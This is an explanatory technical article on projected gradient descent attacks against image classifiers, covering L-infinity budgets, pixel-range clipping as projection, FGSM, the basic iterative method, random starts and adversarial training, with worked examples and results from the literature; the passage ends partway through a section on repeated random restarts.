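# Projected gradient descent on images with an L-infinity budget and pixel-range clipping

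## Images as numbers and the search for a harmful small change

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding a high or low value of a function over a restricted set of points. It takes a step in a direction that improves the function's value, moves to the nearest permitted point if the step has gone outside the set, and repeats. Computer vision researchers use it to search for a small change that makes a model misclassify an image. In the standard version, each colour value must stay within a fixed distance of its original and within the range an image can hold.

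An image with such a change is called an adversarial example if it makes the model err. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces attacks of this general kind to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to find such inputs using gradients, and one of them, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial example".

### Pixels, classifiers and gradients

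A greyscale image is a grid of whole numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, according to course slides from the University of Texas at Arlington. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Software usually divides the numbers by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. The 0-to-1 values of the clean (unmodified) image form a list called x. Images in CIFAR-10, a research collection often used in this field, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 colour values. One brightness level is 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the common limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels.

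A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "cat" or "ship". The label with the highest probability is its prediction. The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label, y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

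The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is another list, as long as the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one colour value rose slightly while the rest stayed fixed. Brightening a value therefore raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if its entry is negative. The calculation takes little compute because it uses the same chain rule as training. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* notes that, unlike in training, the model's parameters stay constant. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) treat an attack as training in reverse, because it adjusts the image to raise the loss instead of adjusting the parameters to lower it.

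### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the change δ (the perturbation), with one number per colour value, and call the largest permitted change ε (the L-infinity budget). Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, state the problem with both of its constraints. In the notation used here it reads:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ,
subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every colour value i.

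Here f is the classifier and L the loss. What the attacker wants is a wrong label, and the loss is a stand-in for that. The label itself changes only in jumps, so it offers no slope to follow, whereas the loss responds to every small adjustment. (One can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list both as common ways to define robustness. PGD with a fixed budget addresses the first.)

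This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and lowers L(f(x + δ), t), the loss computed as if t were correct. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore reports results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker, as when a malware writer wants a detector to label a malicious program harmless.

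The word "descent" can be confusing because an untargeted attack increases the loss, L. Optimisation texts usually state problems as minimisation, and increasing L is the same as decreasing −L. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) accordingly describes PGD as descent "on the negative loss function". A targeted attack does decrease the loss. NIST's summary describes PGD as minimising the loss, which fits targeted attacks directly and untargeted attacks once the sign of the loss is reversed.

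All of this makes the strong assumption that the attacker has white-box access, meaning they know the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that a white-box attacker is realistic, because an intruder who can alter pixels inside a company's systems and has a copy of the model could just as well change the prediction directly. They would rather see work on stickers and printed patterns in the physical world.

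This point seems right about burglary, but it has less force against PGD as a measuring tool. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A search that uses everything known about the model can look for the fault deliberately. They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works.

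### Four measures of size

Researchers define a "small" change to an image in several ways. To illustrate, we can apply the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) to three grey pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.98).

| Measure | Rule | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that change | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.07 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes (ordinary distance) | 0.05 |
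| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.04 |

When measuring L0 in colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, while in some other attacks, each changed colour value counts separately.

The L-infinity size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single value, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may shift every value in the image by that amount. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a perturbation has an L2 size of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual budgets as 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. A perturbation can therefore be within the budget for one measure and several times too large for the others, so robustness figures for different measures are not comparable.

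### Projection and the feasible box

The projection of a point onto a set is the nearest point in that set, measured by Euclidean distance unless stated otherwise. A point already in the set stays where it is. Projection works best on a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Some convex sets have a formula for the nearest point, while others require solving a small optimisation problem to find it.

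The feasible box is the set of all images that satisfy both the budget and the valid range. Each colour value has its own interval, from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). With ε = 0.04, the three pixels above may lie in 0.46 to 0.54, 0.16 to 0.24, and 0.94 to 1.00. The last interval ends at 1.00 instead of 1.02 because 1 is the maximum valid value, which represents white.

Suppose a step of the attack lands on (0.60, 0.22, 1.01). The nearest point of the box is (0.54, 0.22, 1.00). Clipping finds this point by replacing each number outside its interval with the nearest end of that interval. The result is exact because the squared distance is a sum with one term per value, and each term can be minimized separately, since no value's interval depends on any other value. Mishkin, in *Solving Projection Problems using Lagrangian Duality*, derives the same rule more formally for intervals from −1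 to 1, and the documentation of PyProximal, a Python library, gives it for a box with any lower and upper bounds.

Written accounts of PGD often leave out the valid pixel range. For example, the update formula in the 2018 lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues clips only to the budget. Croce and Hein argue that the attacker's true set is the intersection of the two constraints, and that omitting the range distorts this set most under L1, where budgets are much larger. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the valid range shortens the interval of allowed values only for pixel values fewer than eight levels from black or white. It therefore matters more for images such as scanned pages and night skies, which have many values near the ends of the range.

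### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation at all. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives essentially this definition and adds that checking every perturbation is in general computationally intractable. If brightness is measured in whole levels and the budget is eight, each value has up to 17 possible settings. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if none of them are near the ends of the brightness range, the image has 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

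Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and PGD finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. The reported robust accuracy is then 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The 400 failures are certain, since anyone can check the adversarial images. PGD found no adversarial examples for the other 500, but some may exist, because a neural network's loss has many peaks and PGD may have stopped on a low one. A better attack could find more failures, and the 400 already found would still count, so 50% is an upper bound on the true value.

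An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the share of images that have adversarial examples, and the true share can be much higher. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to attack, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of images on the distilled networks, so the low rate had been due to weak attacks.

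One common cause of failed attacks is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients inaccurate or useless without removing the adversarial examples. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes how this inflates measured accuracy. To detect it, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed, and raising the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defence so that an adversarial example is sure to exist, then running the original attack on the altered version. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

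Passing these checks makes an evaluation more believable, but the result is still only an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget fools the network. When Carlini and colleagues reviewed such proofs in 2019, most methods applied only to networks designed with the proof in mind, and the guarantee covered only the specific images examined.

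### Does the budget match what people see?

The L-infinity budget is meant to represent changes that people hardly notice. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of perturbations that captures perceptual similarity, and they considered the L-infinity limit a natural candidate. They also noted that fuller notions of similarity were an important direction for later work.

The main objection to L-infinity distance is that it is a poor measure of whether two images look alike. Shifting a photograph by one pixel makes no visible difference, yet it changes values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255. Conversely, faint noise that is invisible in foliage can be visible on a smooth, plain surface. Mucsányi and colleagues give both examples, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that such measures treat all pixels alike, although people attend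 to edges and salient regions. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the general point that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

The measure is popular partly out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used norms from this family. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human vision well. It also tested several measures against human judgement and concluded against using pixel norms.

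It also argues against the obvious replacements, including structural similarity (SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images) and distances computed inside a neural network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) is more favourable to learned measures such as LPIPS, which correlate better with human judgement, but it examines how imperceptible perturbations can reverse their results too. An attack budget based on LPIPS would have the same weakness.

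The changes made within a budget of 8/255 are small but sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 between its attack images at that budget and the clean images, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. On a minority of the attack images, a person looking closely could see the change.

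The usual reply accepts most of the objection. Carlini and colleagues call this family of limits highly limited and a poor match to real threats. They defend it because it is precise enough for two laboratories to test the same claim and agree on whether it failed. They also argue that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This is unproven but plausible, since a realistic attacker rarely has to keep every colour value within eight levels of the original. The argument covers only models that fail, and a model that passes may still misclassify the same photograph moved one pixel to the left. For defences that claim to work in general, Carlini and colleagues ask for separate tests with rotations, shifts and ordinary image corruption.

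## The sign step and the two clips: experiments of 2014 and 2016

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that needed a lot of computation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a formula that needs only one gradient. The method followed from their theory that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

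### The best perturbation for a linear function

A linear classifier multiplies each colour value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. A perturbation δ changes that score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Each term contains one entry of δ, and the L-infinity budget limits each entry separately, so an attacker can maximise the score one term at a time. The best choice is δᵢ = +ε where the weight is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative, which is δ = ε·sign(w). Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so if the n weights have an average magnitude of m, the score rises by εmn.

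The factor n makes the total large for images. Suppose m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255. Changing one colour value by ε moves the score by about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image together moves it by 0.96. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is 8/255 in both cases. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude m and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the score is εm√n, which here is 0.017, about 55 times smaller than 0.96.

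Goodfellow and colleagues write that the effect can grow linearly with n, but this happens only if the average size of the weights stays the same as images get larger. Engineers usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the scores in a steady range. With such weights, the effect grows with √n. The argument still holds, since √n is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but larger images add less vulnerability than the formula seems to imply.

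The loss of a neural network is not linear in the image. Near the clean image, though, its gradient g gives a linear approximation:

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

This is the same sum with g in place of w, so the best perturbation within the budget is δ = ε·sign(g), which is the FGSM formula. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters. Entries of 5 and 0.001 both lead to a change of ε, because changing one value by less would not allow another to change by more.

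The linear approximation could be poor over a distance of ε, but Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to be good enough because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. A ReLU unit, for example, passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which applies a fixed S-shaped curve to a linear score, because the change that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction also raises the loss most.

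### The panda and the error rates

In the best-known demonstration, the Google classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the reprint of the figure in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The two images look the same to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues equate 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale with the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be almost two brightness levels.

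One photograph is weak evidence, so the tests on whole collections matter more. Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10.

| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, telling 3s from 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
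| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On clean images, the logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6%. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, eight times the common limit of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this budget by noting that each MNIST pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits without difficulty. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images before the attack, so the 0.1 in that row is not a distance on the 0-to-1 scale.

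The RBF network is the best evidence for the linear theory in this set. Its units respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, which makes it very nonlinear. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The evidence is limited because the model was small and shallow. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks of this kind, every version that resisted the attack also made many errors on its training data.

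"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether the errors were specific to individual models and would disappear when predictions were averaged. It combined the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds. The group's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

A theory of shared linear behaviour should also explain why an image made to fool one model often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images for a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier and an RBF network, both simpler models. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. These results fit their suggestion that different networks learn something close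 to the same linear classifier, although they accept that this does not explain every shared mistake.

Training on FGSM images reduced the maxout network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of ±ε left the error rate at 86.2%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) later applied the same kind of training to a large photograph classifier and made it much more resistant to single-step attacks.

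### Range clipping after a full-size step

The 2014 FGSM formula does not clip pixels to the valid range. If a black pixel has a negative gradient entry, the formula gives it a value of −ε, which is below that range. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial on PyTorch's website, therefore clips the result to the range 0 to 1. The clip undoes part of the step, but for a linear loss, no other perturbation within the budget and pixel range increases the loss more.

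Write z for the perturbed image. The linear loss is a sum of terms gᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ), and in the feasible box each zᵢ has its own interval. A term with a positive gᵢ is largest at the upper end of that interval, min(1, xᵢ + ε), and a term with a negative gᵢ is largest at the lower end, max(0, xᵢ − ε). The sign step moves zᵢ to xᵢ + ε or xᵢ − ε. Clipping to the range then turns those two numbers into min(1, xᵢ + ε) and max(0, xᵢ − ε), which are exactly the best ends. (If gᵢ is zero, every position is equally good.)

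For example, if the pixels are x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.98), ε = 0.04 and the gradient is (2, −1, 3), the sign step gives (0.54, 0.16, 1.02), and the clip to the pixel range changes this to (0.54, 0.16, 1.00). The linear loss rises by 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.18. Without the pixel-range limit, it would rise by 0.24. The third pixel has the largest gradient entry and loses half its movement, but the other two pixels cannot use the remaining 0.02 because they have already moved by the full ε. When the budget limits the total change instead, the pixels share it, so clipping one pixel can miss a better solution that moves the others further.

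Inkawhich ran the clipped attack on 10,000 MNIST images with a small network. Accuracy was 99.1% at ε = 0, 87.4% at 0.1, 48.6% at 0.2 and 14.1% at 0.3. The range clip has a large effect on MNIST because most of the pixels are black and the clip cancels any darkening of them, so the attack can only brighten the background.

### From one step to many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, wanted to know whether adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. For this they tested FGSM alongside a repeated version that they called the basic iterative method. It starts at the clean image, X₀ = X, and computes

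Xₖ₊₁ = Clip{Xₖ + α·sign(∇L(f(Xₖ), y))},

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and α is the step size. They used the 0-to-255 scale. For each colour value, the clip is

Clip{X′} = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

Here X is the clean value and X′ is the value after the sign step. The formula enforces both the budget and the valid range. The attack applies it after every step, so it always computes the next gradient at an image that meets both limits. This loop is PGD without the random start, which became usual in 2017.

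Repeated steps help because the gradient at the clean image describes the loss only near that image. Suppose the loss rises as one colour value goes up by three levels, then falls as the value goes up further. A single step of eight levels goes past the peak and may leave the loss lower than it started. With steps of one level, the attack recomputes the gradient each time and reverses direction when the gradient's sign changes, so it stays close to the peak.

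Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changed a value by one brightness level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. A value that moves in a constant direction needs ε steps to reach its limit, so the rule allows a quarter more than the minimum up to ε = 16 and four extra steps above that. They chose this rule as a rough compromise between reaching the edge of the budget and limiting computation. Each step needs a new gradient, so the attack at ε = 16 requires 20 times as many gradients as FGSM.

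Researchers still use both attacks with similar settings. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) tests its models with FGSM and with ten steps of the basic iterative method, at a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. At that step size, a pixel value can reach the budget limit in four steps, leaving six in which it can change direction.

In pseudocode, the loop is:

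```
lower = max(0, x − ε)          # for each colour value
upper = min(255, x + ε)
z = x
repeat N times:
    g = gradient of L(f(z), y) with respect to z
    z = z + α · sign(g)
    z = min(upper, max(lower, z))
return z
```

The two limits depend only on the clean image, so the program computes them once. A targeted attack uses the chosen label t instead of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

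### Three pixels by hand

Take three pixels with clean values x = (2, 128, 250), a budget of ε = 8 and a step size of α = 3. The feasible intervals are 0 to 10, 120 to 136, and 242 to 255. Suppose the signs of the gradient are (−, +, +) at every step.

| Step | After the sign step | After clipping | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 131, 253) | (0, 131, 253) | (−2, +3, +3) |
| 2 | (−3, 134, 256) | (0, 134, 255) | (−2, +6, +5) |
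| 3 | (−3, 137, 258) | (0, 136, 255) | (−2, +8, +5) |

After three steps, each of the three values has reached an end of its interval. Only the second has used its whole budget. The first stops at black after a change of 2, and the third stops at white after a change of 5. Further steps don't change the values as long as the signs stay the same.

FGSM with the range clip gives the same result in one step. It moves the pixels to (−6, 136, 258), and clipping changes them to (0, 136, 255). The loop can produce a different image only if a gradient sign changes between steps. If the sign for the first pixel became positive at the fourth step, that pixel would rise from 0 to 3, one level brighter than in the clean image. FGSM can't make this correction because it computes the gradient only once.

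### Why the double clip is a projection

The clip formula of Kurakin and colleagues contains four limits, but two of them are lower limits and two are upper limits. Let a = max(0, X − ε) be the higher of the lower limits and b = min(255, X + ε) the lower of the upper limits. The formula then becomes

min{b, max{a, X′}}.

If the clean value X is valid, it lies between 0 and 255 and also between X − ε and X + ε, so a ≤ X ≤ b and the interval from a to b is not empty. There are three cases:

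- If X′ is below a, the maximum is a, and the minimum of b and a is a.
- If X′ is between a and b, both operations leave it unchanged.
- If X′ is above b, the maximum is X′, and the minimum of b and X′ is b.

In each case the result is the point of the feasible interval nearest to X′. The formula clips every value this way, so it is an exact projection onto the feasible box.

Many programs use two clips, one for the budget and one for the range. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), for example, writes its attack as a budget clip inside a range clip. The order doesn't change the result if the two intervals overlap. To see why, call the intervals A and B, let their overlap run from a to b, and clip a number z to A and then to B.

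If z is between a and b, it lies in both intervals and neither clip moves it. If z is above b, there are two cases, because b is the upper end of either A or B. If A ends at b, the first clip moves z to b, and the second leaves it there because b also belongs to B. If B ends at b and A extends further, the first clip may lower z but leaves it above b, and the second lowers it to b. By symmetry, a number below a ends up at a. The result is always the nearest point of the overlap. The argument holds whichever interval is the budget and whichever is the range, so the order of the clips does not matter.

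For example, with X = 250, ε = 8 and z = 270, clipping to the budget first gives 258, which the range clip then reduces to 255. Clipping to the range first gives 255, and the budget clip doesn't change it.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result on the 0-to-1 scale, assuming the clean value is valid. They use a general theorem about projections on a line instead of treating the cases separately. They also show that the result fails for an L2 budget, where neither order gives the true projection in general.

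### When the intervals do not meet

The proof requires the two intervals to overlap. They can still overlap when the clean value is slightly outside the valid range. With X = 258 and ε = 8, the budget allows 250 to 266, so values from 250 to 255 satisfy both constraints. With X = 270, the budget allows 262 to 278, and no value satisfies both. The result then depends on which clip comes last. Clipping to the budget and then to the range gives 255, which is 15 levels from the clean value. Clipping to the range and then to the budget gives 262, which is not a valid brightness.

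The single formula of 2016 behaves differently from either sequence in this situation, because it applies both upper limits after both lower limits. For X = 270 it returns 255, which is valid but outside the budget. For X = −20, where the budget runs from −28 to −12, it returns −12, which is within the budget but not valid. In both cases it returns b, the lower of the two upper limits.

Ordinary 8-bit images cannot have values like these, but rescaling can produce them. Inkawhich's MNIST network takes pixel values after 0.1307 has been subtracted and the result divided by 0.3081, so white becomes 2.82. If the attack clipped those inputs to the range 0 to 1 with a budget of 0.25, no value for a white pixel would satisfy both the range and the budget. Inkawhich's code converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale before it takes the step and clips.

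### Inception v3 under one step and many

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a Google classifier, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They varied ε from 2 to 128 levels and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right label is among its first five choices.

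Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Larger budgets made little difference until ε = 32. Accuracy then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. At that budget, the noise was so heavy that people could not recognise the images either, so the failures there show little about the model.

The basic iterative method fooled the model more often and with finer perturbations. Its results improved as ε grew to about 48, then stopped improving. Kurakin and colleagues do not explain the limit, but the step size may be the reason. Every run starts from the original image and each step changes a value by one level, so no value can be more than 48 levels from its original after 48 steps. A run with ε = 64 is therefore identical to a run with ε = 48 for the first 48 steps. The larger budget can help only in later steps, and it will not help if the search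 has already settled near a low local maximum of the loss.

A third attack shows that more effective perturbations existed. Kurakin and colleagues thought many ImageNet errors uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they designed a targeted version that pushes the image toward the label with the lowest predicted probability. It uses the same step size and number of steps as the basic iterative method. They reported exact figures for a separate random sample of 102 images for each attack. The table shows top-1 accuracy at ε = 16, before and after they printed the attacked images and photographed them with a phone.

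| Attack | Clean images | Attacked images | Photographs of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 81.4% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely-label method | 79.4% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

With 102 images, a figure near 30% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between FGSM and the basic iterative method could be chance. The gap between 28.4% and 1.0% is much too large to be chance. Since the targeted attack obeyed the same constraints, nearly every image must have had an adversarial example within 16 levels. The basic iterative method missed many of these examples because of the way it searched. The budget and a correct projection determine which perturbed images an attack may use, and the loss it follows strongly influences which of them it finds.

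The attacks that were stronger on digital files were weaker once the images were printed and photographed. The model then gave the right label to 12.5% of the images on which FGSM had fooled it, compared with 40.4% for the basic iterative method and 72.2% for the least-likely-label method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values that a camera destroys.

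### How linear are networks?

The results for Inception v3 cast doubt on the theory that led to FGSM. If the loss were linear in the image, doubling the budget would double the predicted rise in loss, and accuracy should keep falling as ε grows. Instead, accuracy stayed nearly level from the smallest budgets to ε = 32. A linear loss would also give repeated steps no advantage over one full-size step followed by a clip, since the single step would already be optimal.

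Later measurements are consistent with a loss that is close to linear only over short distances. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM perturbations with those from seven steps of PGD on the same models. At small budgets, the two pointed in similar directions and were similarly effective. As the budget grew, they became less alike and FGSM became the weaker attack. The difference in effectiveness can be very large on networks without adversarial training. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), Evans, Jandu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 95.0% on clean images, 18.7% under FGSM and 0% under PGD, with ε listed as 0.06 for both attacks.

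Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, conclude that the linear theory does not easily explain why iterative attacks are more successful, and that local nonlinearity must be a critical factor. This is a fair objection to linearity as a complete account, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that networks are linear enough for one step to cause many errors.

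In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove something close to that claim for convolutional networks with random weights that choose between two labels by the sign of one output. A single gradient step changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. They prove this by showing that the output is probably close to zero, the gradient is probably not small, and the gradient changes little within a short distance of the image. The output therefore behaves almost linearly for long enough to cross zero. The step follows the gradient instead of its sign, and its L2 length is the same for every image size, so the average change per value is smaller in larger images. The proof covers networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it does not cover trained weights.

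Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features overlap. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet-18 they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is weaker for networks of practical size. Gorton and Lewis, like Salvatore and colleagues, say the field has no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

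## Random starts and training against PGD: the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments of 2017

By 2017, a defence that stopped one attack often failed against another. In response, Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as two parts of a single optimisation problem, and used PGD from random starting points for the attacker's part. Their work made PGD the standard attack and training against it the standard defence.

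### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for network parameters, θ, that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues look for parameters that give a low average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations and L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with parameters θ. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began publishing on them in 1939.

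If the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.69 for every permitted perturbation, the correct label always has a probability above one half, so the model always predicts it. This guarantee requires knowing the true maximum loss, but PGD finds only a local maximum.

Adversarial training alternates between the two halves:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    z = result of PGD on x, from a random start
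    g = gradient of the average L(θ, z, y) with respect to θ
    θ = θ − (learning rate) · g
```

With seven attack steps, each batch needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the update, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

The update treats z as fixed, although the worst perturbation can change when θ does. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which covers functions defined as a maximum. The theorem implies that if an image has a single worst perturbation, the gradient at that perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues also derive a stronger corollary, that a small step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss.

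*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* shows with a counterexample that the corollary is false. It can fail when more than one perturbation maximizes the loss. Suppose that two perturbations are tied, and that changing one parameter by t gives them losses of 1 + t and 1 − 2t. The gradient at the first perturbation is positive, so training on it lowers the parameter. At t = −0.1 the first loss has fallen to 0.9, but the second has risen to 1.2, and so has the worst-case loss. The original proof correctly shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but its next step, that the loss must therefore fall in the opposite direction, is invalid.

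Exact ties may be rare, but with steps of ordinary size, a near-tie can have the same effect. The evidence that the method works is therefore mainly experimental. In the 2017 runs, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* still calls PGD training the "gold standard".

### Random starts and restarts

The basic iterative method of 2016 starts at the clean image, so on a given network it follows the same path every time. Mądry and colleagues first add an independent random number between −ε and ε to each colour value. Repeated runs cover different parts of the feasible box, and an image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. If a single run has a 10% chance of success on some image, 20 runs have an 88% chance of at least one success. During training, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per batch, because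 each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

The update formula in their paper projects onto the budget but leaves out the valid pixel range. The code enforces both. The CIFAR-10 attack script, *pgd_attack.py*, draws the random start and clips it to the range 0 to 255. At each iteration, it takes a sign step, clips the result to the budget, and then clips it to the range. The order of these two clips makes no difference if the original image is within that range.

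One copy of the MNIST script, also named *pgd_attack.py*, has the same order inside the loop but does not clip the random start. About half of the black pixels then start below 0, so the program computes the first gradient at an invalid image. The effect is small because the range clip makes the image valid before the second gradient. For example, a black pixel that starts at −0.20 moves to −0.19 or −0.21, and the clip then sets it to 0.

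### 100,000 runs on each image

A loss with many peaks could make PGD's result depend heavily on where it starts. To test whether it did, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

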